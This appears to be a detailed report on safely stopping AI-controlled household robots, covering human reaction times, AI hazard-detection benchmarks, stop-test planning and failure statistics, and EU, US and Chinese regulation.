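Adding the owner's 5 seconds to *T* would raise the required distance from 1.76 to 9.8 metres for a machine that stays in place, and to 18.3 metres for a robot walking towards someone. These distances show why factories don't rely on a person to stop the machine.

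### Harms that take minutes

An oven's owner has much more time. Suppose someone at the office remotely starts an oven that has a plastic chopping board inside. Using invented figures, if the air warms from 20°C by 10 degrees a minute and the board starts to melt at 130°C, the household has 11 minutes. If a housemate smells something odd after 3 minutes and calls the owner, who takes another minute to answer and open the app, 7 minutes are left. Even 20 seconds of fumbling with the phone would hardly matter.

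However, the machine's own response can be the slowest step. On the cooling curve from the earlier example, an oven at 200°C takes about 20 minutes to cool to 130°C after the heating stops. The owner has to act before the oven gets too hot, so a warning that arrives only at the dangerous temperature is too late.

Noticing a problem can still take longer than all the other steps combined. Someone asleep may not see a message for eight hours, and if the house is empty, nobody will smell smoke. Minutes are enough for a person who receives the warning to act, but the oven still needs a timer and a thermal cut-out in case nobody does.

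### What drivers can do

The best measurements of how quickly people intervene come from cars that drive themselves part of the time and hand control back to the driver when they reach a limit. Researchers measure takeover time, the interval from the car's request or the appearance of a hazard to the driver's first steering or braking.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, report that these averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds.

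Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across all the studies, and combined both approaches in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

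The shortest takeover time the paper describes comes from an experiment in which drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared. The longest comes from one in which a 60-second countdown told drivers when they had to take over, and they waited 19.8 seconds on average. They could surely have acted sooner but had no reason to. Takeover times therefore reflect drivers' willingness to act as well as their ability, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues want future research to examine. A home robot that needs help at once should make the urgency obvious, because people may respond slowly to a polite message.

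#### How much time to allow

A driver who has just touched the brake may not yet have the car under control. Liang and colleagues compare takeover times with the total time researchers recommend giving drivers, which ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allow the comparison, drivers first acted after an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended total left them another 6 seconds. Many experiments gave distracted drivers 7 seconds, but one of the best known found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

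Liang and colleagues find that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. A driver who gets a warning long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm. Older people in one study nevertheless preferred 45 seconds to 15, so the most comfortable warning time can differ from the one that produces the fastest takeover.

A maker that designed for the average user would also fail many of its customers, because some people take far longer than most to take over. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds. A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover another 4.8 metres in the 3.5 seconds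 beyond the average.

A crowded scene also slows people down. In another experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers slowed by about the same amount, and talking on the phone made little difference. A parent in a kitchen full of people and moving pans may similarly need about a second longer to work out which movement is dangerous.

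#### What carries over to a home

Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled took place in driving simulators, and results from real cars can differ a lot. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.1 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the pooled studies. The exact numbers are therefore a weak guide to how quickly people would respond in a kitchen. The general findings, such as that a sound helps and that some responses are much slower than average, seem more likely to hold.

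Stopping a home robot is in one respect easier than taking over a car, because the person only has to press a button, provided the maker has designed a safe stop, and doesn't have to understand traffic and steer through it. The extra 6 seconds after the first touch matter more when an owner or remote operator has to guide the robot's arm, because someone who takes control mid-movement needs time to work out what the robot is holding and where it is going.

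In most other respects, a driver is better placed to intervene than a robot's owner. A driver sits within reach of the brake and usually gets a request to take over, while a robot's owner may be upstairs with the stop button on the kitchen wall. The participants were also people who could drive, whereas a household may include a six-year-old or someone with dementia.

The biggest difference is whether the person is asked to intervene. A robot can ask for help only if its software recognises a problem. If the AI mistakes a crawling baby for a cushion, it won't send an alert, and the owner has to notice the danger unaided. Drivers who got no request, or only a visual one, took longer to intervene than those who heard or felt one. People will therefore probably react late in the cases where their judgement is most valuable.

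### Why people stop watching

Watching a machine that rarely needs help is tiring. Liang and colleagues write that long periods of passive monitoring can fatigue even drivers who aren't sleepy, leaving them less mental capacity to work out what is happening when they have to act. Drivers at least have a reason to watch the road, whereas people buy household robots so that they can do something else while the robot works.

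Suppose a robot needs a person to stop it once in every 1,000 hours of work. At four hours a day, that is once in 250 days. An owner who supervised it would watch it fold towels and load the dishwasher without incident for 249 days, and would have to be just as alert on the 250th. Hardly anyone would do this. If a better robot needed stopping only once in 10,000 hours, its owner would have even less reason to watch.

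The owner's trust is reasonable in this example, since the robot works properly on 249 days out of 250. The danger is that the owner will extend that trust to tasks the robot hasn't been shown to do safely. Months of faultless laundry provide little evidence about how the robot will carry hot oil past a toddler, but after those months the family may well feel safe leaving the room while it does so.

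One remedy, for a few risky tasks, is to let the robot work only while a nearby adult holds down a switch like the one on Universal Robots' handheld control. The adult wouldn't have to search for a stop button, but would still need time to notice a problem, and could hold the switch while looking at a television. Holding a switch would also be far too tedious for ordinary chores. If a task such as carrying a pan is dangerous enough to need this, many families would do better to do it themselves.

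### Stopping a humanoid with a button in hand

Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, measured when people stop a real humanoid that is walking straight at them. Their 41 participants, aged 18 to 44, sat holding a mouse while a Booster T1, a 30-kilogram robot 1.18 metres tall, approached at 0.4 metres per second. They had to press the mouse button when the robot came as close as they found comfortable.

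The robot stopped an average of 62 to 66 centimetres away with its arms down and about 98 centimetres away with its arms stretched forward, measured from its centre to the middle of the chair. Much of the extra distance made room for the arms, since the outstretched hands reached 45 centimetres in front of the robot's chest. The hands still stopped only about half a metre from the middle of the chair.

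A robot at that speed leaves some margin for a late press. Suppose someone presses the button when the robot is one metre from the chair, and the robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, as in the time budget. At 0.4 metres per second, it travels up to 44 centimetres and stops short of the chair. At 1.4 metres per second, it could travel up to 1.5 metres, so it would reach the chair before stopping. Participants might have pressed earlier for a faster robot, since 35 of them said speed influenced their decision, but the experiment tested only one speed.

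Each participant faced the robot in a space 2.5 metres wide and in one twice as wide. Most said the robot's closeness constrained them more in the narrow space, but there was no clear difference in where they stopped it. A designer therefore can't count on people to react earlier in a small kitchen just because they feel more constrained.

This was a test of comfort under nearly ideal conditions. The participants knew that the robot was coming, had nothing else to do and could stop it with one finger. None of them had to notice a danger to somebody else, which a toddler's parent would have to do.

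### Can AI name the last moment to act?

If people often notice a danger too late, software could monitor for it instead, but it would have to recognise the danger early enough to prevent injury.

ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind, includes this problem. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used reports from US hospitals to generate realistic videos of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation turns dangerous. They asked AI models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Five people also judged each video, and the team kept only the videos for which the standard deviation of the human answers was less than one second.

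Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Results varied widely between models. A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds. An early answer causes an unnecessary stop, while a late one may allow the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than OpenAI's GPT-5, which is better for a robot that can stop without falling.

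The same study found that models recognised risks less well in videos than in written descriptions. The gap was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A household robot has to pick out the child, the pill and the open box itself, whereas a written description already names them.

#### Raising the alarm in time

In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a live monitor. They collected 438 generated or simulated clips of household robots doing something dangerous and showed them to AI models two seconds at a time. Annotators marked when the robot first visibly headed towards danger and when harm became unavoidable. An alarm counted as in time only if it came after the first mark and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

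| System | Alarm before any visible danger | Alarm in time | Alarm late, but before the impact | Hazard missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |

The best model, InternVL3.5-8B, raised the alarm in time in only 22% of the clips. More than half of its alarms came before anything was visibly wrong. Every clip contained a hazard, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would raise false alarms during ordinary housework. But a model that raises alarms this early would probably stop a robot unnecessarily many times a day.

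The 0.2-second margin is too short for a walking robot. The G1 needs 0.3 to 1 second just to come to a standstill, so some alarms the test counts as in time would be too late for it. A maker using this test would need to set an earlier deadline to match its own robot's response time.

HD-Guard, Pu and colleagues' own monitor, uses a small, fast model to check the video continuously and passes doubtful scenes to a larger one. It took an average of 3.1 seconds to reach a verdict. Pu and colleagues argue that its tendency to raise alarms about 2.4 seconds early compensates for the delay. This may be true on average, but a monitor that is far too early for slow hazards and too late for fast ones could have the same average.

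Adding those 3.1 seconds to the robot's 1.1 seconds in the time budget gives a distance of about 5.9 metres, compared with 4.8 metres for an alert owner with a button in hand. An automatic stop is much faster than a person only when detection is also fast, as with a light curtain.

#### Newer models

The models in both tests date from 2025, and robot AI has improved since then. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that processes video and plans a robot's tasks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model identifies the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. This task differs from preventing an injury, so the larger error doesn't mean that the new model would do worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on ASIMOV-2.0.

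Hansen and Xu also report that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume by itself once the area was clear. The stop is useful, but in a home a person should check the area before the robot restarts.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking early gives the owner more time to act, but it doesn't help with mistakes the model makes confidently.

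Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes how Gemini Robotics 1.5 should stop when people enter its working area, but says the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Should a maker count on the user?

A person can be a real safeguard because automatic triggers cover only the dangers that a designer thought of. For example, a parent may stop a robot because a child has gone unusually quiet behind the sofa. A person can also stop a robot when its sensors and software all give the same wrong result.

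Human override protects people only when they have enough time to use it. With an oven, a heating system or a robot that is slowly flooding the bathroom, people often have minutes, and a warning and a good remote control protect them. A robot walking towards a child two metres away reaches the child in 1.4 seconds, and the owner in the example needs longer than that just to notice the danger.

Machinery engineers usually treat the person as a last resort behind automatic protection, which makes sense for fast hazards. In the example, the robot travels three times as far before it stops when an alert owner with a button in hand responds as it does when a quick sensor responds. The owner can still deal with hazards the sensor misses.

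This position is weak because it assumes the automatic protection works. Few living rooms have a place for a light curtain, and the AI monitors that might replace it still miss many hazards or react too slowly. A maker could call the user a last resort while depending on them for most of the protection. It is better to make the robot slower, weaker and lighter until simple distance and force sensors are enough, even if it then takes hours to tidy a room.

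A more suspicious view is that human oversight mainly protects the maker. A company can write "supervise at all times" in the manual, knowing that nobody will, and after an accident blame the owner for not intervening in the one second available. After the incident in Cupertino, an employee attributed it to whoever had chosen the wrong dance, although three people had struggled to stop the robot.

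Owners have some responsibility. Someone who covers a robot's sensors, or sends it past a toddler with hot oil after a clear warning, has made a choice that the maker could not fully prevent. A duty to supervise can be fair if ordinary people are able to carry it out, but suspicion is justified when a maker imposes that duty without checking that they can.

A maker that relies on the user to stop a device should therefore measure all four times with people like its customers, including slow and distracted ones, and compare the total with how long each harm takes to occur. If one user in 20 would stop the robot too late to prevent a serious burn, the maker should still include a stop button but design the robot to prevent the burn without it.

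## Testing the stop and checking it against the rules

A robot that stops well in a demonstration may still fall if someone presses the stop button while it is carrying a full pan and turning on a rug. Engineers have to look for such cases deliberately and record their tests so that an outside assessor can repeat them.

The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020) describes safety tests for personal care robots, such as measuring how far a robot travels during a protective stop, running it on a slippery floor and breaking the link to a wireless control. ISO cautions that the methods had not yet been widely used or evaluated. Too few laboratories could run them for a round-robin test, in which several laboratories test the same product and compare results. The plan below borrows from the report and adds what an AI-controlled home robot needs.

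### A test plan for a kitchen robot

Before the first test, the team writes down the safe state, the longest permitted response time and the definition of a failure for each phase of the task. Otherwise the team may be tempted to decide afterwards that a stumble didn't count. The robot must match the production design and run the software that customers will get. ISO says dangerous tests should use dummies instead of people where possible. Cool coloured water can replace the hot oil and shows a spill just as clearly.

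1. Divide the task into phases. For a pan of oil, these could be reaching, gripping, lifting, carrying, lowering and letting go.
2. Trigger every stop in every phase, including each button, the voice command, a push against the arm and each sensor that can stop the robot.
3. Break each link and sensor in turn. Switch off the Wi-Fi, take the battery out of the wireless button, cover a camera, feed the robot a frozen picture and crash the AI's computer.
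4. Repeat the stops on the worst floors, with the heaviest load held high, and with the battery both full and nearly empty.
5. Leave the robot in its stopped state for at least ten minutes, because a standing humanoid can still fall.
6. Ask people who have never seen the robot to stop it.
7. Test the reset, including attempts to restart the robot without one.
8. Run ordinary chores for several days and count the false stops.
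9. Repeat the affected tests after every software update.

A computer should choose the moment of each stop at random. An engineer pressing the button by hand might wait, without meaning to, until both of the robot's feet are on the floor.

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is the current safety standard for these robots. It tells makers to consider people and pets that jump in front of the robot from the side or from above, but doesn't tie this to a particular test. The sensor tests could include a child-sized dummy that slides out from behind a sofa and a weighted soft toy that drops off a counter to simulate a cat jumping down.

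#### Floors, batteries and wear

Unless the maker specifies otherwise, ISO calls for a test floor with a coefficient of friction between 0.75 and 1.0, which gives good grip. That suits a wheeled robot, but a two-legged robot needs tests on both very high-grip and very slippery floors, because the safe-stoppability monitor recognised fewer unsafe states on floors with more grip, and a foot may slide on wet tile.

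ISO also starts its tests with a fully charged robot. A full battery can cause a problem because some motors return energy to the battery when they brake, and a full battery can store little of it. A nearly empty battery is equally worth testing, since its voltage drops under a heavy load and the motors may be too weak to catch the robot's weight.

It also makes sense to test stops on both a new robot and a worn one, because worn brakes and loose joints could lengthen the stopping distance. ISO's test for dangerous voltages takes this approach, using one new robot and one that has already run through the cycles of a typical lifetime.

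Six phases, eight triggers, four floors, two loads and two battery levels give 768 combinations. Testing one stop for each combination takes 64 hours at five minutes per stop. A company selling a $20,000 robot can afford that. The team can first use a simulator to find the combinations where the stop is likely to fail, then test those many times on the real robot.

#### Testing people and the reset

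Participants who know they are there to press a button will react unusually fast. A better test gives them something else to do, such as preparing a salad, and has the robot start doing something harmless but obviously wrong, such as putting clean towels in the sink. The group should include older people, wheelchair users, and children accompanied by their parents. The team measures how long each person takes to notice, decide and reach a control, and records which control they try first.

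To test the reset, an engineer stops the robot and then sends start commands from the app, the AI and a remote operator's desk. None of them should move the robot. The engineer then presses the reset, and the robot should stay still until it receives a separate start command. The team repeats the test after restoring lost power and connections, and with the reset button taped down.

| Test | What to record | What counts as a failure |
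|---|---|---|
| Stop in each phase | Time and distance to standstill, final position, where the load ended up | A fall, collision or spill, or a stop that takes too long |
| Lost link or sensor | Time from the fault to the first reaction and to standstill | The robot carries on, or resumes by itself when the signal returns |
| Ten minutes stopped | Every movement of the joints and feet | A fall, a dropped load or a slow drift towards a person |
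| Untrained users | The three human times, the robot's response time and every wrong attempt | A person who cannot stop the robot before the harm would occur |
| Reset | Every movement between the stop and the new start command | Any movement before both steps are complete |
| Ordinary chores | Hours worked and the cause of each stop | More false stops than the maker's own limit |

The team must report every attempt, including failures it attributes to a badly laid rug. If engineers change the robot after a failure, they must restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the robot.

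### What a run of successes proves

Suppose each stop fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* stops in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which failure rate would make such a run happen only 5% of the time. The answer is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

and any higher failure rate would make the run even less likely. For 12 stops, *p* is 22%. A robot that fell in more than one stop in five would therefore still have a 5% chance of passing all 12 tests.

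| Stops without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 768 | 0.4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For long runs, dividing 3 by the number of stops gives nearly the same result. The 12 Siemens trials in which the G1 lost its connection tested four kinds of fault three times each, so the 22% holds only if all four are equally likely to make the robot fall. Taken separately, each kind of fault could still have a failure rate of up to 63%.

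One failure doesn't have to end the test. If the team leaves the robot unchanged and counts the failure, it needs 473 stops in total, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%. The team should decide before testing whether a failure will extend the test, because a team that keeps adding stops until the results look good can eventually pass by chance.

A robot's true failure rate must be far below 1% for it to pass reliably on the first attempt. If the rate is 0.4%, the robot has only about a 30% chance of getting through 299 stops without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 5,800 stops.

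Even a 1% failure rate would be too high for a popular product. If 10,000 households each stopped their robot once a month, there would be 120,000 stops a year and up to 1,200 failures. Most would hurt nobody, but in some the robot could fall onto a toddler. About 3,000 test stops without a failure would lower the upper limit to 120 failures a year. At five minutes per stop, the tests would take 250 hours with one robot, or 25 hours with ten robots in parallel.

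The same arithmetic applies to user tests and response times. If 59 randomly chosen users all stop the robot in time, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than one user in 20 would fail. With 59 measured response times, the maker can be equally confident that at least 95% of stops are no slower than the slowest one measured. A safety distance should therefore be based on a time near the slowest measurement, not the average. If the robot does chores for 100 hours without a false stop, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100 hours, or one every eight days for a robot that works four hours a day.

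All these figures rest on the assumption that the tests resemble real use. Three hundred stops on the same dry tile provide little evidence about stopping on a loose rug, even if the calculated failure rate is low. A robot that passes deliberately harsh tests will probably do better in an ordinary kitchen than its test results suggest. The team should publish the test conditions along with the failure rate so that readers can judge both.

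### Why a software update can void old results

An update to the AI may leave the stopping software untouched and still make stops more dangerous. The AI decides where the robot is, how fast it moves and what it holds when the stop begins. The overall chance that a stop fails is

*F* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + *p*₃*f*₃ + …,

where each *p* is the share of stops that begin in a particular situation and each *f* is the chance of failure in that situation. The stopping software influences the *f* values, but the AI influences the *p* values.

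The table uses invented numbers for an update that makes the robot quicker and more willing to lean over counters.

| Situation when the stop begins | Chance of failure | Share of stops before the update | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on both feet | 0.1% | 80% | 60% |
| In mid-step | 1% | 19% | 30% |
| Leaning over a counter | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| All stops together | | 0.37% fail | 1.36% fail |

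The failure rate almost quadruples, although the stopping software hasn't changed. An update can also make failure more likely within one situation. For example, increasing the robot's walking speed from 1 to 1.4 metres per second gives it about twice as much kinetic energy when the stop begins.

A maker that releases an update every month may not want to repeat the whole test plan each time. The best way to save work is to have the safety controller enforce fixed limits on speed, reach, lean and load, and to test the stops at the edges of those limits. A new AI cannot take the robot beyond them, so most of the old results remain useful. Engineers still have to test combinations, because a robot that stops safely at full speed or at full reach might fall when it is stopped at both.

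A change to the balancing software, the safety controller, the fallback controller or the limits should trigger the full test plan. A new version of the AI should trigger at least a random sample of stops during the chores it now performs differently. Learned failure detectors also need new thresholds.

After these tests, the maker can send the update to a small number of homes, record every stop and restore the old version if something looks wrong. This is a sensible last check, but it shouldn't replace laboratory testing, because the families did not agree to test whether the robot falls.

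### European law

The EU's main law on stopping machines is the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the safety requirements in Annex III, a machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stop commands must take priority over start commands. Once the machine has stopped, it must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned.

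Following that last rule would make a two-legged robot fall, but the Regulation also allows an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid's maker would have to rely on this provision and show that the monitoring works, and could start with the ten-minute test in the plan.

Most machines also need an emergency stop, under rules that largely match those in ISO 13850. In general, a person must restart a stopped machine deliberately. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard, but a maker would find it hard to prove that for a home with children.

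#### Machines that learn

The Regulation has special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. For safety software in general, a log of the versions installed after the sale must cover five years, which would help an investigator identify the version running when a robot fell.

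A "defined task" is an awkward requirement for a robot that its maker advertises for any chore. The maker could define the task by its limits, such as no loads above 5 kilograms, no hot objects and no stairs. It's also unclear whether a model that learns in the maker's data centre and then stays fixed in the home counts as self-evolving. A cautious maker would assume it does, especially if updates arrive every month.

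If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before the product goes on sale. A robot whose learned monitor is its only protection for a child would need this assessment, but one that relies on a simple force sensor, with the learned monitor as an extra, might not. The law therefore gives makers a commercial reason to choose the force sensor design, which is also easier to test.

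#### Machine or household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. The European Commission's guide to the older directive describes these appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. It lists washing machines and vacuum cleaners as examples, but treats electric gardening machines as machinery. The Regulation therefore covers a robot mower but not an oven.

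A humanoid that loads the dishwasher is hard to classify as either an appliance or machinery. It does housework and has Wi-Fi, so its maker could argue that it is an appliance. But it also walks, lifts heavy things and may hurt people in ways a washing machine can't. The draft revision of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2024) has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Regulation's requirements, which suggests that its committee expects at least some service robots to count as machinery.

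The safer course is to meet the machinery requirements whether the robot is classed as machinery or an appliance. If a robot with Wi-Fi counts as an appliance, the Radio Equipment Directive still requires it to be safe, and meeting the IEC 60335 appliance standards is one way to show that it is. Those standards provide much less guidance on machines that can fall on someone.

#### The AI Act and general product safety

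Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to understand its limits and avoid relying on it too much.

Article 14 covers high-risk AI, so it would not automatically apply to every home robot. Under the Act's original wording, AI built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or the product itself, under certain EU product laws and those laws require an outside assessment. A learned monitor with a safety function could meet this test. The AI that decides how to fold a shirt might not, which is odd because that is usually the system someone needs to stop.

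The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also considered regulating AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so a maker should check the current consolidated text before assuming Article 14 applies directly.

The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied since December 2024 and fills gaps that more specific laws leave for consumer products. It requires makers to consider children, older people and people with disabilities, and how a product's learning functions may affect safety. Makers must also report accidents to the authorities. The Regulation has no detailed rules for stop buttons, but a robot that most older people cannot stop would be hard to defend as safe.

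### ISO 13482 and the argument over its revision

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but following them helps a maker show that it has met the law. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers "mobile servant robots", which travel and perform tasks such as handling objects. It excludes toys, flying robots and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour.

ISO requires makers to consider wrong decisions by the robot and differences in users' knowledge and abilities. Makers can verify the safety requirements by methods such as practical tests, measurements, examining the software and reviewing the risk assessment. For an AI-controlled robot, they have to rely mostly on practical tests, because examining the software reveals little about what a large neural network will do.

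The 2014 edition also warns that nobody had complete, internationally recognised data on the pain and injury that collisions cause. In a footnote, it tells users of ISO 13855 to check whether that standard's figures, such as its walking speed, suit older people and children.

The revision has a wider title, covering service robots at home and at work, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. According to ISO, it excludes cleaning robots and mowers that have their own IEC standards. But it covers a robot with several uses if one of them falls within its scope, so a vacuum that also fetches things with an arm might have to meet both this standard and the IEC one. The old scope includes pets and property where appropriate, while the draft's scope mentions only human safety. A maker that follows the draft should still test for risks to pets.

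ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the revision as a final draft that has been in the approval phase since July 2025. Until ISO publishes the revision, the 2014 edition remains the current standard.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, considers the revision inadequate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. For example, a robot that hesitates in a doorway may lead an older man to step around it, and his unusual step may then confuse the robot, a problem that testing the robot alone would miss.

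Lee mainly objects that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but sets no binding criteria or tests for those that arise when people and robots interact. He also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the committee treats as normal. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, yet the working groups do not systematically include them.

IEEE Spectrum prints no reply from the committee, but the drafts and test methods address part of the complaint. The 2024 draft has a compulsory annex on how well safety functions must perform and a clause on verifying the robot's autonomous decisions, and ISO/TR 23482-1 includes a test of whether the robot identifies objects correctly. It is also unfair to expect a standard to provide enforcement, which is the job of governments. Lee is still right on one point, because the object test is optional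 guidance and a robot that can recognise a cup may still respond badly to a confused person.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls or broken hardware. Far fewer addressed cybersecurity, standards or social questions. Sárosi also found that the main safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Few researchers have yet collected the evidence that Lee's proposals would require.

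Without waiting for the committee, a maker can extend its tests with untrained people to someone who uses a walking frame, someone with dementia accompanied by a carer, and a child who wants to play with the robot. The team can then record how the robot affected each person's behaviour as well as how quickly it stopped.

### What US regulators can require

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not approve household robots before they go on sale. It can issue a compulsory safety standard, but by law it must generally rely on a voluntary one if that would reduce the risk enough and most makers are likely to follow it. Where a compulsory rule exists, the maker must certify that its product complies, and an accepted outside laboratory must test children's products.

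The CPSC requires the blade of a walk-behind lawnmower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. A robot has no handle for the user to release, but the agency could set a similar time limit for a robot's stop button if voluntary standards failed.

The CPSC has stronger powers after a sale. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. After a hearing, the agency can order the company to warn customers and repair the product, replace it or refund the price. It can also ask a court to act against an imminent danger. A robot's repair may be a software update, which would need the same stop tests as any other update.

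This system relies heavily on voluntary standards such as UL 3300, the US and Canadian standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. UL Solutions' *Consumer and Commercial Robots* offers certification to UL 3300 and ISO 13482, including for household and humanoid robots. A certificate is useful because an outside laboratory has checked the product. Before relying on it, a buyer should ask which version of the robot's software the laboratory tested and whether it assessed stopping the robot in the middle of a chore.

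Under the American approach, the agency may learn about a dangerous stop only after someone has been hurt, but it can act against any hazardous consumer product, even one that no standards committee anticipated.

### China's rules for humanoids

In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

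The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth sets rules for testing robots in simulation. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with a lead drafter of the part on motion control, reports a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. A robot moving at that speed with the G1's worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds would travel at most 55 centimetres before stopping, compared with 1.5 metres at NEO's walking speed.

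Under the same standards, a robot should update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. Both help a robot keep its balance during a stop, but meeting these requirements doesn't show that it will. The required 90% success rate for picking up rigid objects also measures usefulness rather than safety, since a robot could meet it and still drop one cup in ten.

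The trade site RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes all six standards as recommended, so a maker could apparently ignore the speed limit without breaking the law, even though Beijing Daily calls the limit a safety red line.

China's science ministry addressed stopping more directly in ethical guidelines issued on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the guidelines call on developers to provide for manual intervention and the transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. These provisions cover the stop, override and handover that a home robot needs. Xinhua's report mentions no response times or tests, so an assessor would have little to measure.

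On 2 December, MIIT proposed nine compulsory standards for humanoid robots, with comments open until 9 December (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that their subjects include electrical safety, mechanical safety, data recording and ethics.

The proposed ethics standard attracted attention for a one-click switch that would turn off a robot's emotional mode. Stan links the switch to rules that would stop robots from encouraging emotional dependence. It is not an emergency stop, so a robot could lose its affectionate manner and still carry a pan of hot oil towards a child. Makers should keep the switch well apart from the emergency stop and give the two controls different colours and labels. A rule on stopping the robot's movement is more likely to appear in the planned mechanical safety standard.
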